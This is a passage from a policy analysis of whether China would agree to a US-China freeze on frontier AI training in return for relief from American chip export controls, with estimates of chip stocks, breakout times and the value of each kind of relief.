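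State media have applied this complaint to safety measures too. In *正听丨谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？*, a July commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Hu Dingkun (2026) accused Washington of using "safety" as a pretext to limit foreign access to American models, creating an artificial gap that preserves the American head start. Hu cited the export controls that the Commerce Department placed on two Anthropic models in June and the restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These measures limited who could use a model, not whether training could continue, but a reader who accepted the argument would expect the same motive behind an American proposal for a freeze.

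No Chinese official has publicly said that China would stop training if the US lifted its chip controls. Official statements treat technology barriers as wrong whether or not there is a freeze. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, came closest to linking the two issues. She told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation would consist of if Washington wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier compute.

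### The comparison with no freeze at all

A Chinese government deciding whether to sign would compare a freeze under the controls with having no freeze, not with the ideal assumed in the lock-in argument, in which China catches up. Without a freeze, the controls would also stay, and American developers could use their larger stock of chips for training. In the 289 days that China's million chips need for a run of 10^28 operations, 11 million could complete one of 1.1×10^29. A freeze would prevent the United States from using its surplus for such training, the use most likely to extend its lead.

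A freeze would therefore hurt China if its best models had been catching up with the American ones, as Cai believes, and help it if the Americans had been pulling away. Alberto thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic now dominate progress, and that a slowdown need not threaten Western dominance because China is too far behind. He offers no measurement of the gap. Hu Xijin estimates it at three to six months, but he is a commentator who says he is no AI expert.

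Recursive self-improvement could make it harder for China to catch up without a freeze, because a company with more chips can run more AI systems on research and so turn its compute advantage more directly into better models. The Free Press Journal reported that panellists at the Hong Kong forum where Gao Wen and Gong Ke spoke agreed the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. Under those conditions, a country with a fraction of the chips has a strong interest in a freeze, even one that leaves the controls in place, because the gap would probably grow faster without it.

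American opponents of a freeze argue the opposite, that it would erode the American lead. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. The experts in Qi's report thought that even a slowdown would protect that edge. A freeze that both countries kept to could not worsen both of their positions relative to each other, so at least one of these claims is wrong or depends on expecting the other side to cheat. Sam Altman said that slower internal development had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, but OpenAI slowed while its rivals could continue.

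The controls also predate any freeze and would outlast it unless Washington chose otherwise. A freeze would not take any chips from China, but it would change how the shortage affects the country. The shortage now limits both training and using models, and researchers can partly make up for it in training through ingenuity. Under a freeze, they could still reduce the compute needed to run existing models, if the terms allowed it. If a Chinese model did the same work as an American one on a third of the compute, the eleven-to-one American advantage in running copies would fall to less than four to one.

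Bauschard, who teaches debate and writes about AI, argues that a lead matters when it changes what one country can do to another, and that drones or cyber defences also depend on factories, energy, engineers and minerals. Countries could still compete in all of these during a freeze. Chinese companies could keep putting existing models into cars and factories, and foreign customers could keep choosing those models. Hu Dingkun cites figures from OpenRouter, an American platform that gives users access to many companies' models, showing Chinese models handling more than 60% of its traffic. One platform is weak evidence about the world market, and its users may be unusually sensitive to price, but the figure suggests that a country can trail at the frontier and still win customers.

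Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing fear that its time to act was running out. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which suggested that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were about to build human-level AI. A freeze would reduce that fear by stopping the American advance, but would not remove it if Beijing believed that the United States could break out within a month.

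### If Chinese chip output grows during the freeze

Chinese factories would keep making AI chips during a freeze, and a long freeze would give them time to make more. The effect on breakout is easy to calculate if the earlier example's assumptions hold and the next run still needs 10^28 operations.

| Stocks in millions of H100-equivalents | Chinese run | American run | American head start if both begin on the same day |
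|---|---|---|---|
| At signature: China 1, United States 11 | 289 days | 26 days | 263 days |
| American stock doubles, Chinese stock does not | 289 days | 13 days | 276 days |
| Both stocks double | 145 days | 13 days | 132 days |
| Chinese stock triples, American stock doubles | 96 days | 13 days | 83 days |

Doubling the American chip stock adds only 13 days to the head start, because the American run is already short. Doubling both countries' stocks halves the head start, although the ratio stays at eleven to one. The head start on a run of fixed size therefore depends almost entirely on how many chips China has. The ratio does matter if the United States uses its surplus to train a larger model, since it could put eleven times as many operations into that model as China could in the same period.

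How fast Chinese output would grow is uncertain, and the controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory are meant to slow it. Chinese commentators often claim that the controls speed up domestic development. Lü Xiang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, predicted in Global Times' *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) that blockades would force Chinese companies to do their own research sooner. Cai, who is more careful, expects higher costs at first, then a push towards substitutes, and a leap in capability only after a long process, if one comes at all. She says duplicated investment and poor substitutes could entrench the gap instead.

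The size of the American lead after a freeze therefore depends on how long the freeze lasts. A six-month freeze would end before new Chinese factories made much difference, and the Americans would restart with nearly all their advantage. Over five years or more, China might build enough chips to make an American breakout much less decisive, but only if its factories overcame the equipment controls.

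### Which freezes would lock in the lead

The lock-in claim is strongest if the freeze holds each country to the level of its own best model, or if it bans all training of general-purpose models but lets data centres keep running existing ones. China would then have no lawful way to catch up in model quality, and the United States would have both better models and more chips to run them. If the parties also restricted further training of models already in service, Chinese developers would lose some of the methods needing less computing power that they might use to compensate.

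A single worldwide ceiling would make the claim that a freeze locks in the American lead much weaker, because the chip shortage would delay Chinese developers in reaching the ceiling but not stop them. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and the technique common. If a freeze with a worldwide ceiling came with a ban on distillation, as Amodei's measures against the practice suggest it might, some of the lock-in would return.

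A low enough cap on the compute of each training run would largely keep a freeze from locking in the ranking of models. If the cap were 10^27 operations, China's million chips would finish the largest permitted run in 29 days, so Chinese developers could reach the same limit as the Americans. American laboratories could not use their extra chips for a larger run, but they could still run many more experiments and discover better methods that way.

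A speed limit would let the largest permitted run grow over time. Suppose it starts at 10^28 operations and triples every year. The second year's run would take 79 days on the American stock of chips and 868 on the Chinese stock, so only the Americans could keep up with the limit unless China's stock also tripled. The gap would widen because of the chip controls. The speed limit would restrain the Americans whenever they wanted to go faster, and China would still be better off with it than without it.

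If the parties shut down their large clusters altogether, training would stop and neither side could run extra copies of its models, so the United States would lose its advantage in daily use. It would keep its breakout advantage, as it would under any other form of freeze, because idle chips can be switched back on. That advantage would last until the chip stocks themselves changed, through Chinese production, relief from the export controls, or an agreement to put American chips out of use.

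## How much does Beijing still want relief?

Beijing has good reasons to want relief, which would give China more chips for daily use and shorten the American head start in a breakout. Yet since 2025 Chinese officials have turned away many of the finished chips that Washington agreed to license, while Chinese companies have tried to buy as many as they could. The concession's value depends on which restriction Washington eases.

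### From open demands to silence at summits

Beijing treated the October 2022 controls as an attack on China's rise and regularly called for their removal. Xi raised them with Biden, and Chinese officials reportedly tied progress on AI safety to the controls at Geneva in May 2024. But in September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry listed eight results of Xi's visit to Washington without mentioning export controls or repeating its usual complaints about American technology restrictions, The Korea Times reported. China's summary of the November meeting in Shenzhen also omitted chips, according to CNA.

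Chinese ministries kept objecting between summits. In June a Commerce Ministry spokesperson urged Washington to "correct its erroneous practices as soon as possible" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry called the November rule on remote access "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). Beijing's stated position has therefore changed little, but Xi no longer seems to press it with the American president. He may need relief less, or he may expect a refusal. China's handling of chip imports is better evidence of which is true than the summit statements are.

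### Companies want Nvidia's chips more than the government does

Chinese companies bought about a million Nvidia H20 chips in 2024, more than twice their purchases of Huawei's competing Ascend 910B, according to the political-risk firm RANE. After Washington let H20 sales resume in July 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. They sent letters asking leading companies why they used "less advanced" chips instead of domestic ones, and told them not to use the H20 for government or security work. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the chip and that state-funded data centres had to stop using foreign accelerators.

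The much stronger H200 got a similar reception. About a month after Trump announced that he would allow sales, Beijing told companies to stop buying while it reviewed the import conditions. Officials considered requiring H200 buyers to also buy a set proportion of domestic chips, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*. By May the US Commerce Department had licensed about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, citing Reuters, attributes the delay to guidance from Beijing. Chinese officials reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities because every H200 passes through the United States on its way to China.

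Beijing now decides on each purchase separately. In January, it approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba together. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in the summer, so the first deliveries covered less than 5% of the approved total. China's planning agency required most of the chips the two companies had bought to stay outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong.

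Bessent said on 20 November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as China built up its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times. But CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that, according to Reuters' sources, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, even though technology companies wanted them. One source said that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s by the end of October, three times the price a year earlier. The unofficial price would be unlikely to have tripled if Chinese companies had lost interest in the chip, so Bessent was probably describing the effect of Beijing's import limits.

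Companies have also rushed to order a weaker chip that needs no special licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card, at a combined list price above $35 billion, and orders from all Chinese customers passed 6 million. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* also reports that the same companies showed little interest in a similar card a year earlier, when they still hoped Washington would allow better ones. Nvidia told partners they might get 5% to 10% of what they had requested. Buyers who expect such a small share have reason to ask for more than they need, so 6 million overstates demand. But even a tenth of those orders would cost almost $7 billion at list price, which is a lot to spend on a weaker chip.

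H200 relief would be worth less to the Chinese government during a freeze than it is now, unless Beijing changed its policy on how companies use the chips. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese processors for inference. A freeze would end much of that training. Companies would still want H200s to serve customers, but Beijing wants them to use domestic chips for that. Relief would keep more of its value under a freeze with a single worldwide ceiling, which would leave Chinese developers some training to do.

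Washington would get little for offering more H200s. Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, both pressed Beijing to let the chip in, and Beijing resisted. Washington could not easily ask Beijing to halt AI training in return for a chip it has already declined to accept in bulk.

### What Chinese factories can replace

Market forecasts give some support to Kyle Chan's explanation for Xi's silence, that Beijing now trusts its own chip industry. TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, predicted in December 2025 that Chinese suppliers would take about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. By August it expected nearly 90%, according to its *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), which credits government encouragement and better domestic manufacturing.

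Other measures give lower shares. Executives surveyed by Bloomberg said domestic products took 30% of their AI accelerator budgets and would take 46% over the following year, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) found that domestic suppliers had gained share much faster in the overall market than in the most demanding work.

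Chinese chipmakers' market share can also rise during a shortage. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects shipments of Chinese high-end chips to grow by about 83% in 2026 while their share doubles from 45% to 90%. If Chinese suppliers sold 45 of every 100 chips in 2025, they would sell about 82 in 2026, and for 82 to be 90% of the market, the total would have to fall to about 91. By TrendForce's figures, Chinese suppliers would gain share largely because Nvidia had left the market, and Chinese buyers would receive fewer high-end chips than in 2025, in a year when they wanted many more.

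Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese buyers took about 4 million AI accelerators in 2025, 2.2 million of them from Nvidia. To supply 90% of that total, domestic companies would have to make 2.2 times as many as they did in 2025. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, may not be able to expand its production of advanced chips that quickly because it cannot buy the best machines. High-bandwidth memory is another constraint, because China has barely begun to produce it. Huawei has been using up a stock it bought from Samsung and is moving to memory of its own design, while CXMT, China's main memory maker, was preparing to make a more recent generation in late 2026.

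A transcript that appeared online in July, which nobody has authenticated, purports to record a May meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. In it, Liang says he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and received 16,000, or 8%. He puts Huawei's capacity for the year at about 750,000 chips, to be divided among all Chinese AI companies, and expects the shortage to last around three years. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. The capacity figure is lower than the 812,000 accelerators that Huawei shipped in 2025 according to the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, though the two numbers may count different chips. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, with Huawei supplying more than half, or over a million.

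Other evidence supports the transcript's general picture. DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia's for training, though it kept Huawei's for inference. Companies also rely heavily on rented and smuggled chips despite the extra cost and legal risk, which suggests that legal domestic supply falls far short of demand.

If the shortage lasts about three years, relief on finished chips loses value over time. A Chinese company short of compute would gain a lot from 500,000 H200s in 2027, when Chinese chips are scarce and mostly weaker. By 2030, the same H200s might add little to what Chinese factories could supply. If American negotiators save this relief for a better moment, Beijing may no longer want it.

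### Which restrictions matter most

The list below ranks forms of relief from most to least valuable to Beijing, judging from what it has asked for, what it has retaliated against and what its factories lack. The order is likely rather than certain, because no Chinese official has published a ranking of the controls.

Beijing probably wants relief on chipmaking equipment most. More and better machines would let China make more of its own processors and memory, which would advance its self-reliance policy. The benefit would arrive slowly, so this relief suits a long freeze better than a short one.

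High-bandwidth memory comes next, and it might come first in a freeze of a year or two. It is one of the few items Beijing has reportedly asked for by name. According to RANE, Beijing pressed Washington to ease the memory controls as part of the trade talks in the summer of 2025. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C already do more arithmetic per second than the H20 but have less memory bandwidth, in large part because of those controls. Better memory would therefore improve chips that China can already make, and would help most with inference, which most kinds of freeze would still allow. Chinese firms could also stockpile it. Relief on memory will become less valuable if CXMT learns to mass-produce modern memory.

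Remote access ranks third. Chinese companies rely on it for a large part of their compute, and in data centres abroad they could use chips more advanced than the H200. When the Commerce Ministry protested the November rule, it accused the United States of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry seems to have been as angry about American authority over third countries as about compute. A week later, Beijing extended its suspension of the gallium ban, which suggests it was not ready to give up much to keep access to rented chips.

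More licences for the H200 would be worth least to Beijing, for the reasons already given. Relief that covered Nvidia's Blackwell chips would be worth more, at least to Chinese companies. Sellers in the unofficial market ask over 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, more than three times the price of an H200 server. Beijing has not yet had to decide whether to allow Blackwell imports, and its fear of depending on US chips would apply to them too.

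Beijing's interest in Entity List relief is hard to compare with its interest in chips because the list covers many industries besides AI. China's harshest retaliation so far, the rare-earth controls of October 2025, followed the rule that extended the list to subsidiaries. That suggests Beijing cares more about the list than about any chip, but the rule affected far more companies than a chip control does.

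### Is chipmaking equipment a red line?

Chim Lee, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told CNA that limits on chipmaking equipment are "likely to be a pretty big red line for China". He was speaking about the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would further restrict sales of that equipment, and cited Beijing's stated willingness to retaliate.

The claim is plausible because Chinese factories still depend on foreign machines. The bill's targets include the Dutch company ASML's sales to China of immersion lithography tools, which print the fine patterns on chips. Losing these tools would hurt the factories that Beijing is counting on to make replacements for Nvidia's chips. The threat of retaliation is also credible, since China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 and got Washington to back down.

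But Lee's red line concerns new restrictions. Beijing has lived with the existing equipment controls since 2022 without breaking off talks, and there is no report that it made their removal a condition of any recent deal. If Triolo is right that Beijing would retaliate against any new control, equipment may not be a special case. Beijing is also trying to do without foreign machines. Companies that build new chip factories in China must now show that at least half the equipment comes from Chinese suppliers, and the long-term goal is all of it, The Decoder reported, citing Reuters. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura, whose revenue rose 30% in the first half of 2025, might lose orders if the controls on their foreign competitors were lifted.

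The red line is therefore better evidence of what Beijing would punish than of what it would make concessions to get. It does suggest that Washington could make a smaller offer, a promise to add no equipment controls while a freeze lasts. China could still buy the machines it can buy today, and Washington would not have to lift any existing control. Chinese officials might answer that the Busan agreement already entitles them to such a promise.

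### Why Beijing discounts relief that Washington can withdraw

When a Chinese company buys Nvidia chips, its engineers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and the company has less reason to order from Huawei or help Huawei fix faults in its software. If Washington later cuts off supply, the company must rewrite its programs for chips from domestic makers that have had fewer customers and less practice. On this reasoning, a few years of relief followed by a new ban could leave China worse off than no relief at all.

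Chinese officials watched Washington block the H20 and then release it again in 2025. After that reversal, Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argued that such partial concessions would not stop Chinese investment in Huawei's products, because companies had learned over the previous three years to prepare for another crackdown. Rhodium describes Beijing's principle as never leaving the country's security and economic stability at the mercy of its main adversary. Lutnick's wish to see Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology must have strengthened the case for that principle.

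Rhodium Group also identified a reason for China to keep building its own chips even when relief is generous. If Washington eases the controls whenever Chinese products catch up, to protect Nvidia's sales, then each improvement at Huawei brings further relief without any concession from Beijing. Later events fit this fairly well. Washington licensed the H20 and then the H200, and Trump has suggested that Blackwell may follow. A freeze would be a large concession for relief that China's own progress may bring anyway.

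The argument that Beijing places little value on American chips is weaker while chips are scarce. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an imported H200 does not take a sale from it. The H200 gives a Chinese developer compute that nobody else could have supplied, and Washington cannot take the chip back once it is in a Chinese data centre. The harm to Huawei comes later, as developers stay with Nvidia's CUDA software and fewer become regular users of Huawei's chips. Beijing's policy of rationing H200s for training and steering inference to domestic chips looks like an attempt to get the compute while limiting that harm.

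The discount also depends on what Washington eases. Rented compute is the least secure because a new rule can end access within months, as the 90-day deadline in the November rule shows. Stockpiled memory chips stay in China and keep their value after a ban. Lithography machines also stay, but they need foreign spare parts and maintenance, which Washington could try to block. Beijing should therefore offer the most for goods that Chinese companies can receive early in a freeze and keep using if the agreement fails, but American negotiators have the most reason to withhold those goods.

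## What would each kind of relief cost the American lead?

The cost of relief depends on how many chips China already has, because a shipment shortens a breakout much more when China's stock is small. Chinese companies do not publish that number. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives an estimate for each source of supply from before the November rule on remote access:

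| Source of compute | Median estimate in H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The first and third rows rest mostly on sales data and company reports. For smuggled and rented chips, the analyst ran simulations that repeatedly pick a random value for each uncertain number and tally the results. A colleague worked backwards from the compute that Chinese models need for training and serving users, and reached nearly the same total. The agreement is reassuring, but a single indictment, over chips allegedly diverted from the server maker Supermicro, raised the estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

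*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, puts smuggling through 2025 higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates. One starts from indictments and press reports, which allege the diversion of almost 300,000, and assumes that about a quarter of such schemes come to light. The true detection rate is unknown, so Epoch AI allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each one sells.

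These counts can be used to check the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate that Chinese firms rent 24% of their compute and smuggle 22%. ChinaTalk's numbers imply that they rent 36% and smuggle 16%. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's gives 34% and 22%, so IFP's smuggled share looks about right and its rented share may be low. IFP and ChinaTalk both want stricter enforcement, and high leakage figures help their case. The same figures also show that the controls have held China back less than the written rules suggest.

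### How large the American advantage is

By the end of 2025, the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. If China could use 2.8 million of them, everyone else had about 17 million, or about six times as many. The United States' own advantage over China was smaller, since some of the 17 million belong to companies in other countries.

Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, gives a larger ratio, about eleven to one, but only if Washington tightens its restrictions. It attributes the figure to "one study" that it does not name. A rough check supports it. Without the smuggled and rented chips in ChinaTalk's count, China would have had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents and the rest of the world 18.6 million, or about thirteen to one. But Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and the paper asks for those tighter restrictions, so the company gains if readers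 believe they would produce an eleven-to-one lead.

The breakout example in which China has 1 million chips and the United States 11 million therefore describes a case where the controls work well. If China used all 2.8 million chips in ChinaTalk's count for the same run, it would finish in 103 days instead of 289.

The ratio can also change fast, because factories now make more compute in a year than existed before. In a separate comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei would make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, or 6% at the high end of the estimate. Anthropic cites an analysis with nearly the same result, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and points out that Nvidia is only part of American supply because Google and Amazon design chips too.

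IFP's forecast for Huawei is lower. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), Senate testimony by a Hudson Institute fellow who wants tighter controls, quotes it as 62,000 to 160,000 chips equal to Nvidia's B300, against 6.89 million for the United States. The Huawei range is 160,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the conversion. Epoch AI's estimate is probably higher because it includes chips built with foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, and Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if the company has only Chinese memory. The interested parties and the independent count therefore roughly agree on Chinese production.

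### Older chips such as the H200

The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but reads its memory 40% faster. According to IFP, H200s provide about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300, the flagship of Nvidia's Blackwell line, and 70% as much arithmetic, so a Chinese company could match an American training cluster by spending roughly 50% more. The H200 is also 32% faster than Huawei's Ascend 910C at arithmetic and has 50% more memory bandwidth. The gap is probably larger in practice, since DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

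IFP puts the advantage of Nvidia's Blackwell systems over the H200 at inference far below the 30 times that Nvidia has advertised. A 30-fold advantage would make the H200 nearly obsolete and its sale almost harmless. IFP attributes a factor of 2 to a 4-bit number format that few developers used at the time, 3.5 to poor links between the H200s, and 2.5 to the H200's lower price. Dividing 30 by all three leaves an advantage of 1.7. The correction for links is the weakest, because it assumes that Chinese engineers could restore a way of connecting H200s that Nvidia no longer seems to sell. For the work that suits Blackwell best, IFP accepts an advantage of up to five times.

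IFP also estimated how unlimited H200 sales would change the American advantage in chips made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China. IFP then modelled nine scenarios in which Chinese buyers spend as much on H200s as they would have on Blackwells, get 70% as much compute for the money, and receive up to $15 billion in subsidies. The advantage falls to 1.3 to 4.0 times if American developers calculate with 8-bit numbers, and to 2.1 to 6.7 times if they make full use of Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic. IFP published these estimates in December 2025 to argue against the sales, and because its baseline assumes no smuggling, the fall looks steeper than it would from China's actual position.

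The licences Washington has granted reportedly allow 75,000 chips per customer, according to King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026). With about ten licensed firms, that is at most 750,000 chips. Added to a stock of 1 million, they would cut the 289-day run to 165 days. Chinese import limits have so far kept deliveries to a small fraction of the 750,000. But part of the potential loss to the American lead is already beyond Washington's control, because about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong this autumn and Beijing could release them whenever it liked.

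H200 sales to China could also reduce American supply. The H200 and Blackwell chips use the same type of high-bandwidth memory and similar packaging, but a wafer yields less compute when it is used for H200s. When factories are full, a chip made for China may replace a more powerful one for an American customer. The January rule requires exporters to certify that this will not happen, but their claims are hard to verify while every supplier faces shortages.

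### Current chips

A B300 does about two and a half times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so 800,000 of them would add 2 million H100-equivalents. At about $40,000 each, the price Epoch AI uses, they would cost $32 billion. That is less than the list price of the workstation cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have recently ordered, so Chinese companies could probably afford them.

Two million more chips would cut China's run from 289 days to 96. The United States, which needs 26 days, would have to start its own run by day 70 instead of day 263 to finish at the same time. If it needed 60 days to prepare, it would have to discover the breakout by day 10 instead of day 203.

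Limiting sales to a weakened Blackwell would do little to protect the American lead. Nvidia's proposed B30A has roughly half the performance of a B300 at half the price, so a buyer could order twice as many. IFP estimates that a cluster of B30As would cost about 20% more than an American one of equal performance. With unlimited B30A sales, the American advantage in 2026 production would fall to a factor of 4.0 in a cautious scenario, and in an aggressive one China would be slightly ahead.

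Blackwell also does three times as many calculations a second with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, a speedup the H200 lacks. When IFP wrote, it knew of no developer that trained large models with 4-bit numbers at scale, but if the practice spreads, every Blackwell in China will be much more useful for training. Huawei is unlikely to offer a substitute soon. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with peak performance close to an early Blackwell's to arrive in late 2028.

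Chinese companies already have some Blackwells. After Washington stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, their subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore could apparently buy whole Blackwell servers, as Feith told the Senate. BIS stated on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence. Epoch AI believes that roughly half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. Legal sales would change less than the official ban suggests, though they would bring far more of the chips, along with Nvidia's support and repairs.

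### High-bandwidth memory

Memory relief would help Huawei produce more AI chips, because its factories can make processors faster than the company can get memory for them. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, forecast that SMIC would stop limiting production of Huawei's Ascend chips as capacity for advanced wafers rose from 45,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 a month in 2027. Epoch AI agrees that memory is the tighter limit. Half of Huawei's planned chips for 2026 use a slower kind of memory because there is not enough of the fast kind.

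Before the December 2024 controls, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. Each Ascend chip is worth between half and three quarters of an H100, so if a relaxation let them buy that much memory again, it would add roughly 500,000 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Chips built with the new memory might begin to appear within half a year.

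Unrestricted memory sales could add more. In an Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could give it in 2028, which raises its output that year from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. If the sales were legal, the main limits would be money and the supply of memory. Nvidia would still make about nine times as many H100-equivalents as Huawei that year, down from about a hundred times as many. In the breakout example, 11 million H100-equivalents would let China finish the run in 26 days instead of 289.

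The companies that make this memory already cannot meet demand, and Nvidia takes about half the world's output. Nvidia's 2026 chips provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, and by 2028 Nvidia's chips should provide about nine times as much. If total supply did not grow, selling memory to Huawei would take several times more compute from American buyers than it gave China.

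### Chipmaking equipment

The effect of equipment relief is hard to quantify because it depends on how well Chinese factories would use the machines. IFP forecasts that Chinese output will stay at 1% to 2% of American output in 2026, assuming that the United States and its allies keep and strengthen the equipment controls. Feith thinks these may be the most important of all the controls.

China cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Without them, the best mass-production process at China's SMIC fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the process Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI doubts that China will build such machines before 2030. If China could buy them and learned to use them well, it might fit roughly twice as much compute on the same area of silicon.

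In the first year or two of a freeze, equipment relief would add almost nothing to Chinese chip output, because factories must install the machines, adjust them and reduce defects before output rises. After that, it could add more than any other kind of relief. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China expands memory production eighteenfold without new access to foreign equipment, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Better machines would raise output further. A negotiator who expected a freeze to last six months could treat equipment as the concession that would reduce the American lead least, but over five years it would probably reduce the lead most.

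### Remote access

Relief on remote access would mostly restore the access Chinese companies had before November 2026. ChinaTalk's median estimate of that access is about 1 million H100-equivalents. King's upper bound is 9 million, which she calculated by taking the 20 million sold and subtracting sales to China, sales to companies that do not offer cloud services, and the compute reserved for American frontier laboratories. Anyone could rent the remaining chips, so Chinese customers share them with other customers. King's lower bound is 670,000, and she thinks the true figure is probably closer to that.

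Chinese companies can probably use distant data centres for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data over long distances. According to the Financial Times, as cited by Anthropic, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also considers rented compute sufficient for frontier training, though some military uses need chips that the user physically holds.

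Access to rented compute would return within weeks, since the data centres already exist. It is also the easiest kind of relief to withdraw, because the operator can end a customer's access while the chips stay where they are. In a breakout, a Chinese company would have to hide its forbidden run from the operator, and Washington could order the operator to stop the run partway through. A million rented chips would therefore shorten a secret run by much less than a million chips in China, unless a Chinese company owns the data centre.

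The table applies the earlier breakout example's assumptions to each kind of relief. The Chinese run starts with a stock of 1 million chips and takes 289 days without relief.

| Relief | Possible addition in H100-equivalents | When it would arrive | Length of the Chinese run | Could Washington take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200s up to the reported licence caps | 750,000 | Months | 165 days | Only chips not yet delivered |
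| 800,000 Blackwell B300s | 2 million | Months, if Nvidia can supply them | 96 days | Only chips not yet delivered |
| 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory | 500,000 to 1.5 million | From about half a year | 193 to 116 days | Only stacks not yet delivered |
| Chipmaking equipment | Almost none at first, possibly millions a year later | Several years | 289 days at first | Machines stay, but spare parts and service could stop |
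| Remote access at its former level | About 1 million | Weeks | 145 days if nobody cuts it off | Yes |

### The cost if the freeze holds

IFP says that more compute lets the United States train better models, support more AI companies, and run more copies of its models with more computing time for each answer. A freeze would suspend the first benefit, so extra Chinese chips could not produce a model that overtook the American ones. IFP also notes that at least half of AI compute goes to training. Once training stopped, American companies would have a great deal of spare capacity for inference, and a Chinese gain of 2 million chips would matter less to the United States than it would now.

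But in the example, 2 million extra chips would still reduce the American advantage in running models from eleven to one to less than four to one. Chinese companies would put them to work quickly. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, came close to the limit of its servers and stopped taking new subscriptions until it could add capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Chan testified to Congress that Chinese industry concentrates on efficient models, wide adoption and physical uses such as robots, partly because it lacks compute. More chips would help China in each of these areas during a freeze.

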